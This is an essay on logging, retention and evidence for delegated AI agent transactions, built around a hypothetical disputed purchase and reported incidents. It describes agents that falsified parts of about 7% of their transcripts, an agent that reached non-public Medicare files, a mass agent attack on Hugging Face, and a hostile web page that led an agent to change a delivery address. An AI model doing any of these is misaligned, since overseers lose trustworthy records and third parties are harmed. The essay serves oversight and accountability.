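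OpenAI also had the transcripts of its agents' work, which Hugging Face lacked. They showed that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined some of these transcripts with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. It estimated that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 in the attack.

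METR's data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the falsifications it found were small, but they are another reason to record actions outside the agent as well.

Self-chosen names caused confusion too. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects. It learned on its third visit that the word was part of an agent's name, and two agents had used it.

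The other case took longer to discover. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. If the agent had used a channel that adds a signature naming OpenAI to its requests, and the portal's operator had noticed them, the operator could have asked OpenAI about them in June. When neither happens, the receiver may have to wait until the company running the agent finds the activity in its own records and reports it.

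### Retention and access

That delay is a problem if the receiver has already deleted its logs. A website that kept its access logs for 30 days would have deleted those from 18 June before August. CloudTrail's standard event history goes back 90 days, so B would have lost the entries from Ana's purchase by the time of the dispute unless it had saved them separately. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each company's security policy, so A and C could both follow AIMS and still find that B had deleted its part of the chain.

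The EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. An agent that buys bearings probably isn't high-risk, and six months is much shorter than the six years a supplier has to sue over an unpaid invoice in England. Firm A should put a retention period in its contract with B.

The contract also needs to cover access to B's logs. They contain other customers' orders and prices, so B has good reasons not to hand them all over. B could release only the entries for one purchase, but then Firm A has to trust B's selection. An outside investigator who reads everything and reports only what is relevant would be better, though B still influences what the investigator can see.

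METR's investigation shows how much reconstruction depends on cooperation. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and OpenAI let them come back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR said no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

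OpenAI (2026) also said that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. Few buyers of bearings could get this kind of cooperation from a supplier.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. In Ana's case, investigators might only need to establish which address B's agent received and which it sent.

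A company can have difficulty analysing even its own logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Keeping data in-house would matter just as much if B were analysing its customers' orders.

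### Personal data and evidence in court

A delegation record can include personal information, such as what Ana asked for, when she was working and what she was allowed to spend. European data protection law limits how long companies may keep this information, though it makes some allowance for legal claims.

AIMS calls for monitoring systems to correlate events across agents, tools and services. But it also recommends passing on derived tokens to make correlation harder, and limiting what companies disclose to each other to what the next authorisation decision requires. A stable identifier for Ana in all five companies' logs would help the investigator, but it would also let B and C combine their records of everything she buys.

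A random identifier for each purchase is a reasonable compromise. B and C would log it, and only Firm A would keep the record linking it to Ana. In a dispute, Firm A could disclose that one link. But if C has to check Ana's personal authority to approve the purchase, it still needs her name or a stable substitute. And if Firm A loses its record, B and C still have a complete chain but can't identify the person it leads to.

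The records may also have to convince a court. B's signature on the order is good evidence against B, but Firm A's own log is weaker evidence for Firm A unless someone outside saved a hash of it at the time. European law presumes that a qualified electronic timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, shows the correct date and that the data it covers is unchanged. Such a timestamp would help Firm A prove when the log existed, but not that its agent sent the factory's address.

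Courts can also trust computer records too much. In Britain, prosecutors used figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. They should be cautious about B's log too, particularly where B's own agent wrote the entries.

### Should everyone have to keep the same records?

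B pays to store and protect its logs, while much of the benefit goes to Firm A and C. In this dispute, B might be better off without the logs, because they could show that its agent read the hostile page and changed the address. Observer reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, but this advice gives B little reason to keep records that could be used against it.

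Missing records at an intermediary are the best argument for a common duty. Firm A can negotiate with B, but not with every further agent that B's agent might hire. Reid and colleagues say their framework identifies coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. They don't make policy recommendations, but missing records at an intermediary look like one of these gaps.

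The cost depends on what companies have to keep. Suppose B handles a million requests a day and keeps a one-kilobyte record of each for 180 days:

`1,000,000 × 1 kB × 180 = 180 GB`

Storing this would cost less than $4 a month, at about two cents per gigabyte. If B also kept 20,000 tokens of text for each request, or roughly 80 kilobytes, it would need 14.4 terabytes, at about $290 a month. Securing the text, searching it and answering requests for it would cost much more than storing it. METR estimates that its investigation, which included experiments as well as reading the transcripts, used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free.

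The privacy objection is stronger, and it also applies mainly to the full text. Prompts and web pages can contain trade secrets, passwords and personal details of people uninvolved in the dispute. A law requiring every company to keep this text for years would give thieves many more places to find such information.

A narrow duty would avoid most of this. Each company that passes on a delegated request would have to log the time, a hash of the request, and the issuer and identifier of both the token it received and the one it sent. It would have to keep these records for a fixed period and disclose the entries for a disputed transaction to the parties involved. The investigator could then connect Ana to the order even if B had deleted every prompt. If Firm A and C had kept the messages they sent and received, the investigator could also use the hashes to check whether the warehouse's address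 was already in the request that reached B.

The narrow records wouldn't show why B's agent changed the address. For high-value orders, Firm A could pay B to keep the full text for longer, encrypted with a key that neither company can use alone. A logging duty also wouldn't have produced a record at Hugging Face that named OpenAI, because the agents there arrived without a delegated request.
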